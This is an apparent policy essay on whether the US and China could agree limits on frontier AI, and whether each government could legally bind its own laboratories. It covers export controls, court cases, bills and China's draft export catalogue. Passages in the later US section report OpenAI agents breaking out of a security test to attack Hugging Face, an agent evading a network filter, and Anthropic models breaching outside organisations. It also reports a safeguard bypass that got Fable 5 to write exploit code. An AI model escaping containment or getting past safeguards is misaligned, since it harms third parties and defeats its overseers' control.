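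For example, suppose that limits on AI run from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a complete halt), and that each party accepts any proposal closer to its own favourite than 0 is. A government that favours 6 would accept any limit on the scale. A laboratory that favours 2 would accept only limits below 4. Four more laboratories with favourites between 2 and 6 would not narrow the range of acceptable limits, since they would accept everything the first one accepts. But a single laboratory that wanted no limit could block every proposal. So if the companies are veto players, the most reluctant one determines how strict an agreement can be.

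Veto players can also protect an agreement once it exists, because a government that can sign one without anyone else's approval can usually abandon it just as easily. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) contrasts the United States and Italy, where many actors must approve a change and policy is stable, with Britain and Greece, where one player can change policy quickly.

### The step from firms to governments

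People who count two players and people who count a dozen can accept all of this theory. They disagree about whether each government can make its own laboratories obey. If both governments can, neither has to worry about what the other's laboratories are tempted to do, and the bargain has only two players. Otherwise, any laboratory might break the agreement, even if both governments sincerely intend to keep it.

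The earlier calculation shows how much the strength of enforcement matters. Suppose the two governments have twelve laboratories between them, and each government and each laboratory complies with probability 0.95. The whole arrangement then holds with probability 0.49. If enforcement raises each laboratory's probability of compliance to 0.995, the arrangement holds with probability 0.85, close to the 0.90 for two governments alone. Enforcement would not need to be perfect, but it would need to make the laboratories much more likely to comply than they would be voluntarily.

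The case for counting only the two governments as parties is that states routinely bind companies without their consent, as they do with taxes. Companies may find a legal limit easier to accept than a voluntary one, because it also restrains their competitors. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the two countries' share of computing power lets them decide how to control advanced AI, although they are sceptical about stopping its spread. The weakness of the case is that it assumes a government with jurisdiction over a company is also able and willing to control it.

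### Ferguson's five families

Ferguson makes the most vivid case that the companies count too. He sees one barely controlled race among the companies and another between the superpowers. He compares the leading American laboratories to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting to dominate a huge new market. He thinks a federal regulator would control them no better than the FBI controlled organised crime in the decades after the Second World War.

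Ferguson's main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 50 organisations, but not OpenAI, access to the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Ferguson considers the project a threat to Anthropic's rivals disguised as a precaution. He worries even more that it could lead Beijing to fear an American cyberattack and try to take control of Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips are made, before one happens.

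Ferguson proposes a settlement for each race. He wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He wants the United States and China to use what he calls their duopoly on advanced AI to stop Mythos-level models from spreading, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime tried to do with bombs. He thinks that less competition between the superpowers would also give the companies less reason to behave like the Mafia. He expects China to have good reason to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, whereas the Soviet Union waited until it had caught up.

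The two halves of this argument are in tension, because if Washington is as helpless as the FBI once was, it cannot promise Beijing that American companies will keep the superpowers' agreement. Ferguson leaves open whether a dominant company or "the Feds" will bring order. His own account suggests that the helplessness is partly a choice, since he says the American government consciously decided not to regulate AI, and prosecutors did eventually break up the Mafia's ruling commission in the 1980s. His claim about China's incentives is also disputable, because a country that is behind may fear an attack but may equally fear that an agreement will keep it behind.

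The time to reach a bargain is short in any case. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that other developers, including publishers of open models, would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

The stronger argument for treating the companies as parties is political. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose AI rules. In May 2026 the White House postponed an order creating a voluntary review of new models. Politico, as cited by Ferguson, attributed the delay to opposition from David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. President Trump signed a weaker version in June. In Putnam's terms, even a proposal that required very little of the companies was hard to ratify.

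### Small enough to bind, for now

Andrade, the student who counted about two dozen laboratories, is more hopeful about the same small group. His China Focus essay compares AI with a decade of American tariffs and export controls, which failed to pull companies out of China because the companies found ways around the rules. He cites a study of Japanese multinationals in China, which found that 81% adopted some strategy to reduce their risk between 2012 and 2022, but only 18 to 20% decoupled. He writes that Washington faced about 50,000 exporters in 2019, whereas in AI it would face laboratories whose chief executives the two governments could summon by name. Most of these laboratories, he adds, have close ties to the state.

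Andrade doesn't expect this to last. Chinese laboratories are selling access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, capable open-weight models are spreading, and the Pentagon has fallen out with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. He sees these as early signs of the kind of network that defeated the tariffs, and concludes that a rule that would bind today may no longer do so in five years.

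Andrade is probably right that twenty laboratories are easier to find and inspect than 50,000 exporters. But Olson's theory suggests that the laboratories are also better at organising against a rule they dislike, since each has a large stake in the outcome. In an example from Andrade's own essay, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, publicly warned against the export controls. A government's ability to summon a chief executive does not settle whether the ease of monitoring a small group outweighs the difficulty of overruling it.

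### Too many for either count

Other writers think AI has already spread too far for a bargain among two governments or a dozen firms. Klyman and Piliero say that tens of firms and countries are developing AI, and that many models only one generation behind the best can be downloaded. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives the most thorough version of the argument. A cartel of suppliers works only if its members control something that nobody else can obtain, which for nuclear weapons is plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers move them, Chinese firms may learn to make better ones, and more efficient algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

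The article also argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because its value rises gradually with its quality, while even an old bomb transforms a country's position. If a model slightly behind the best is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the few companies at the frontier will not control the uses that matter. Both pieces therefore recommend rules on how people use AI. Klyman and Piliero, for example, suggest a joint American and Chinese pledge to limit its use in influence operations.

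This is a serious objection to any bargain that aims to keep existing abilities out of everyone's hands. It is weaker against a bargain that aims to slow the development of the most capable new models. Only a few companies can build those today, and if the danger lies in abilities that no model yet has, a hundred organisations with last year's abilities do not need to be parties. The delay such a bargain would achieve depends on how quickly the organisations that are behind could reach and pass the limit.

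### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable, is some evidence of how a frontier company thinks. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

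A company with this rule is in a position closer to the stag hunt, another game Oye describes, than to a prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is the better choice whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each is tempted to chase a rabbit in case somebody else does. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 10 to a laboratory, racing is worth 6, and holding back while somebody else races is worth 0. The laboratory will hold back if it thinks there is more than a 0.6 chance that all the others will too. It will therefore hold back with one rival that is 95% reliable, but with eleven such rivals the chance falls to 0.57 and it will race, although all twelve would prefer joint restraint.

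The change therefore counts against relying on companies to restrain themselves individually. If every laboratory adopted the same rule, only a laboratory far ahead of all the others could ever pause. The implications for governments are less clear. A company that refuses to stop alone might obey, and even welcome, a law that stopped everybody. But the rivals that matter to Anthropic include Chinese companies, so an American law would not be enough, and Anthropic would have to believe that Beijing was enforcing its side of the bargain.

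Anthropic may also want more than equal restraint. Ferguson quotes a May 2026 statement in which the company urges American policymakers to lock in a 12-to-24-month lead over China. Such a lead might satisfy Anthropic's condition for pausing, but Beijing would hardly regard it as a fair basis for a bargain. Anthropic could also favor this policy for commercial reasons, and other laboratories may disagree, so the statement does not prove how the industry would respond to an enforced limit.

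### More people to notice cheating

The calculations above leave out one advantage of large numbers, which is that a violation is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If 300 employees know that their laboratory is breaking an agreement, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 employees, it is 26%. The independence assumption is as doubtful here as before, since fear of dismissal or prosecution could silence everyone at once, particularly in China. A company could also limit the knowledge to a small team.

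Competitors have reason to watch one another because they lose money if a rival cheats while they comply. They are also able to, since they hire one another's staff and study one another's models. Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese laboratories over distillation show that a company will investigate its rivals and publish the results. Competitors also have reasons to exaggerate, so their reports would serve better as grounds for an inspection than as proof. A single state laboratory would have no domestic competitor to report it, and its employees might regard silence as a patriotic duty.

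Information from a whistleblower or a competitor could shorten the time it takes to discover a violation, and in the price-setting game, faster discovery makes up for a large number of firms. But the game also assumes that cheating leads to punishment, so somebody with power over the laboratory still has to act on the information.

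## Can Washington bind American laboratories?

If an American laboratory broke an agreement with China, the federal government would have to stop it. A president can promise Beijing that American laboratories will respect a limit, but the promise alone gives him no power over them. He needs a law that allows him to order them to comply, and the will to enforce that order against some of the richest companies in the country.

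### From a promise to a duty

Under the Constitution, the president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present consent. Presidents can also make executive agreements without that vote. Congress approves some of these by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did the Interim Agreement of 1972, and presidents make others on their authority alone.

Any of these would bind the United States toward China, but might not bind a company in California, as *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows. The International Court of Justice had ruled that American authorities violated a treaty by failing to tell arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate, and that American courts had to review the convictions. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. The justices accepted that the United States had an international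 duty to obey the ruling, but held that American courts could not enforce it without a statute and that the president could not make it enforceable by memorandum.

A treaty is self-executing if courts can apply it without a statute. An agreement in which each government promises to keep its own laboratories below a limit probably would not qualify, since it lets each government decide how to do so. Criminal penalties would need a statute in any case.

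Presidents have sometimes bound private parties through executive agreements. To end the Iranian hostage crisis in 1981, President Carter agreed to suspend American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, largely because Congress had long accepted such settlements. But in 1952 the Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no statute authorised the seizure. An order to stop a training run would be more like the steel seizure, because Congress has no tradition of letting presidents shut down a lawful business to satisfy a rival power.

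So the president needs either a new statute or an old one that already covers what he has promised.

### Powers already on the books

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the strongest of the older statutes. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence before software or technology leaves the country or is released to a foreign national inside it, which lawyers call a deemed export. Commerce can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without a public rulemaking. The Act also shields most of these decisions from ordinary court review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But the controls apply only to exports and similar transfers, so they do not cover a laboratory that trains a model in Texas with American staff and keeps the weights to itself.

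The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to defence contracts, allocate scarce materials and demand information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the information power to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act is much less suited to stopping a company from doing something, since Congress wrote it to get things produced. A president could perhaps allocate chips away from a training run, but he would have to persuade a court that this promoted the national defence.

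The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The act is unlikely to cover an American company training a model on its own chips. Congress also exempted informational materials such as books, films and news. In 2020 two federal courts relied on that exemption to block Trump's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok, reasoning that it covered the videos users shared. A laboratory could argue that the text and code its model produces are exempt too.

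A laboratory could also invoke the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to publish it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued to publish his own encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that source code is protected expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. Their court later withdrew the opinion and never replaced it, but another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is speech. The argument is weaker for model weights, because people don't write them by hand and can't read them. It matters most for developers who want to publish their weights and should matter least for a cap on training compute, which restricts an industrial process rather than a publication.

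Judges also defer more to Congress than to a president who stretches an old law. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected users' free-speech claims and upheld a statute that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

### The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best test of these powers came in June 2026 and concerned export controls. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The government learned of their report.

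At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was needed, but he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

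Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases if applied across the industry. Anthropic complied despite these objections, and later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although it also says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

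The legal basis was thin in places. Lutnick cited the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies, and a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the result had little precedent, because Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked the power. The military intelligence regulation was also an odd basis for a rule that covered every Canadian, because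 it concerns only particular countries.

Four members of the House, two from each party, raised similar doubts in a letter of 18 June from the office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether he had skipped a consultation the Act requires and whether his department had tested rival models by the same standard. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the United States, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's statutory authority and interfered with the company's contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

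Lutnick eased the order on 26 June by letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he credits Anthropic with promising to work with the government on standards and releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, which Mayer Brown says had asked it to limit the launch. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models, and the company restored access the next day. The suit may therefore never produce a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

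Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

The episode is strong evidence that Washington can interrupt a release, but not that it can limit training. After one letter, Anthropic took its best models offline worldwide, even though it thought the order was wrong. But it remained free to train a successor. The ban on access for foreign employees would have slowed that work had it lasted, but a laboratory could have reassigned staff or hired Americans. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, a problem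 that better identity checks would solve. Anthropic also chose to negotiate, while a company with less to gain from good relations might have gone to court immediately, and would have had a decent case.

### What the laboratories have only promised

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed the voluntary review order that his advisers had fought over in May. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it directs agencies to set up a framework in which developers may give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out treating the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Within two weeks of the signing, the administration nevertheless required a licence from one company.

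The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nvidia and the developers in the leading group (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

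The accord may still help a bargain with China, because auditors who already know a laboratory's systems could later check compliance with a limit on training. But the accord would not keep a company in the bargain once staying in became expensive. A signatory that withdrew would lose some goodwill in Washington, and the value of that goodwill depends on who is president.

### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

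A dispute over military use shows what happens when a laboratory refuses a government demand. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

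On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He told its executives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. As the court pointed out, these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

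The courts split. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. It also found that the designation did not meet the terms of the statute Hegseth had used, though it stressed that the department could buy AI from whomever it liked. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers risks from "any person", while the federal statute in the California case covers risks from an "adversary", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm. One of the three judges dissented on that point, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*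 (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still contesting the decision in mid-November.

Anthropic was refusing a contract, which any supplier may do, so its refusal does not prove that a frontier laboratory can defy the American state. Hegseth had a statute that might have made his demand a legal order, but he did not use it. When the company received a legal order in June, it obeyed within hours.

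The dispute shows how much the government wanted the product. Soon after the ban, the department was still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". By August, officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos. A government that depends on a company's model for its security will hesitate to seriously harm the company. That dependence gives the largest laboratories some of the influence that Agnew and Batzel had over Carter, and it gives officials a reason to exempt military models from any limit they agree with Beijing.

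### Money, rivalry and pauses

Laboratories can also try to stop a law from passing. Leading the Future's well-funded campaign against AI rules is the clearest example, but the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. But Anthropic also argues for keeping a lead over China, which implies support for tight chip controls and opposition to any deal that would let Chinese laboratories catch up.

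AI became an election issue despite the money. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters in November's congressional elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

By then, the two leading laboratories had stopped some of their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had found that its own models breached outside organisations during tests.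 In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company suspended the remaining training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

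These pauses show that a laboratory can stop a large training run and restart it weeks later without going out of business, so it could comply with a government order to stop. They are poor evidence that companies would keep a US–China limit voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic were each dealing with failures in their own systems, which could have brought lawsuits and regulation, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to resume.

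The president may be more reluctant than the companies to limit AI. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Trump vowed at the end of the month never to "stifle" AI. Tsebelis's theory of veto players implies that the support of two laboratories makes little difference while the president prefers no limit.

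### Congress at the end of 2026

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law giving the federal government power over the training or release of frontier models, though several bills would grant that power.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, comes closest to what a bargain would need. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover training, unlike the June order. But a cap negotiated with China would apply to every training run above the threshold, including those that posed no imminent risk, so the secretary would need broader power to enforce it.

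The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. OpenAI plans to spend an average of about $137 million a day on compute in 2026, so it could afford the fine for some time. The bill also leaves out models that a company has not offered to others, such as the unreleased model involved in the attack on Hugging Face or one being trained in secret.

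Other proposals focus on release. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 if needed, to examine a powerful model before release. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

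The prospects of a law binding American laboratories are better than they were before the elections, but still not good. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, including eleven Republican senators. A treaty would also need eleven Republicans, because it requires two-thirds of the Senate. If Trump had negotiated the bargain, he would presumably sign the law that carried it out, and some Republicans would follow him.

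The binding federal rule that appeared in November was aimed at Chinese developers. Commerce issued it on 16 November as an interim measure to close a loophole that had let them rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of Congress also wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Such restrictions could make a bargain harder, because access to chips is one of the few things a president can offer Beijing in return for restraint.

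### Which duties could Washington impose now?

The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of duty, based on the law as it stood in early December 2026.

| Duty on a laboratory | Can the president impose it now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs and test results | Probably, under the Defense Production Act | The next president can revoke it |
| Submit models for testing before release | Only through voluntary deals and pressure | The June 2026 order disclaims mandatory approval |
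| Keep models or weights from foreigners | Yes, at least for some weeks | Courts have not settled whether remote access is an export |
| Withhold a model from Americans | Not directly | Needs Congress |
| Stay below a limit on training | No clear power | Needs Congress |

The law is therefore weakest where an arms-control bargain would probably depend on it most. Washington could already promise Beijing that it would collect information about American training runs and block the export of particular models. Beijing might welcome the information if Washington agreed to share it, but an export ban would do little to reassure a government that fears what the United States will do with its models at home.

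Informal pressure can extend these powers. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, when it had good reason to think that refusing might bring it a similar letter. With only five leading laboratories, a determined president could probably get a pause of a few months by asking, particularly if China were pausing too and the companies were already worried about their own systems. A longer limit would give the companies more time to sue, lobby or wait for the next election.

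A statute would also make the promise more believable. Lutnick lifted the June order as easily as he had imposed it, so Beijing would have to assume that a training limit imposed by a similar letter could be lifted just as easily. If Congress wrote the limit into law, a president who wanted to abandon it would need Congress to repeal it, or would have to stop enforcing it in view of China, the courts and rival laboratories.

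## Can Beijing bind Chinese laboratories?

Beijing's power over its laboratories is much less in doubt than Washington's. An American president who wanted to limit training would have to persuade Congress and then defend the law in court. In China, the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, so a laboratory that dislikes a decision can appeal only to other officials. But Beijing might not keep using its power to restrain laboratories, since its priorities for AI have changed every few years.

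### From registration to a summons

Chinese laboratories deal with the state most often through registration. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion has had to assess the chatbot's risks and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard, the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those that evaluators sample. The rules apply only to models offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a far more capable model for its own use without registering it.

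The commerce ministry also controls exports through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American assets. The addition gave the Chinese government a say in the sale.

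The government also reviews foreign investments and acquisitions for risks to national security. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main economic planner, leads these reviews and can block a deal or order the buyer to undo it.

Officials also have a presence inside some companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Party rules call for a party organisation in any firm with at least three party members, and company law obliges the firm to accommodate it. These arrangements give officials information and a voice, but there is little public evidence of a party committee or a state-appointed director overruling a laboratory on what to train.

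Beijing can also summon a company's executives. In November 2020, regulators called in Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and the heads of its finance affiliate, Ant Group. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have raised more than $34 billion. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the internet regulator ordered Chinese app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi later left the New York exchange. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took effect just as quickly, but he needed an export statute and could restrict only foreigners.

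None of these measures limits training. Chinese law controls what a company offers the public or sends abroad but not how large a model it trains at home, and American law has much the same gap. The gap matters less in China because officials can tell a company to stop without first finding a statute. They could also cut off its electricity, which state-owned companies supply.

### The export rules of 16 October

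On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would put the country's most capable AI models in the export catalogue. It would add 40 technologies in all, of which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) counts 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. Companies could not export 14 of the 40 at all and would need a licence for the other 26. Of the AI technologies, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

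The proposed bans cover AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and advanced agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for sensitive settings such as defence.

The licence requirement would cover the core technology of the leading models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model would qualify if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten.

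The compute test would currently cover no released Chinese model. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites Epoch AI's estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the size test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

The two tests give such different results because of a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its network for each token, or short piece of text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. One Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active at once, going by its name. If Alibaba had trained it on 35 trillion tokens, the compute would be 6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model of the same size that used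 its whole network for every token would need about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same data, five times the threshold.

A joint limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be convenient because American officials already know the figure, which President Biden's reporting order used and a California law still uses. But it would currently restrict American laboratories without affecting any released Chinese model, so Washington would probably want a second test.

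The top-ten test gives officials wide discretion. According to ChinaTalk, a model could qualify through its general performance, a specialised skill, its safety, its training efficiency or the number of requests it receives worldwide, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. So a company could not know in advance whether it needed a licence, and the ministry could argue that almost any prominent model was covered.

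Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how the model reaches foreigners. The commerce ministry explained the distinctions in a Q&A, which the technology site ITHome reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How foreigners get a model on the licence list | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| They use it online, through an app, a website or a connection to the developer's servers | No licence |
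| They run a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| The developer installs it on somebody else's servers abroad | Licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence for the release, and no control once the weights are public |

Unlike Lutnick's June order, the Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using the models online while the ministry decided who could have the underlying technology. This makes commercial sense because foreign customers can pay for online access without learning how the models work.

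The proposed controls are surprisingly generous to published weights, given that nobody can recall them. The ministry promised to grant automatic licences almost as soon as companies filed. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thought it unclear what this would mean in practice. Companies would still have to apply, and the ministry could start refusing their applications. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly argues that Beijing is not stopping the outflow of open models but has made clear that it can.

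The rules were apparently still not final in early December. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 17 November Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, describes the final scope as unsettled, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also calls the rules a proposal. Law firms sometimes publish such notes some time after writing them, so they are weaker evidence than their dates suggest. On 30 November the commerce ministry did issue controls on certain legged robots, in force from 29 December, according to ITHome's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制* (2026). But it issued them under a separate law on goods with military uses, so they are little evidence of when the AI rules will follow.

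One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, a company has had to register with the commerce ministry before it transfers any of the 40 technologies abroad, licenses them to a foreign user or passes control of the company that owns them to a foreigner. The requirement also covers transfers already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

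The same data would help enforce a bargain, because the ministry would learn which companies hold advanced models and who receives them. But companies must judge for themselves whether they must register, and a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in China has nothing to register.

### What the laboratories changed in the autumn

Several laboratories became more cautious before the licence rules could bind them. The commerce ministry had been talking to them since at least July. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, by Graham Webster of Stanford University, discusses a Reuters report that the ministry had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Reuters' sources did not know whether or when any limits would apply.

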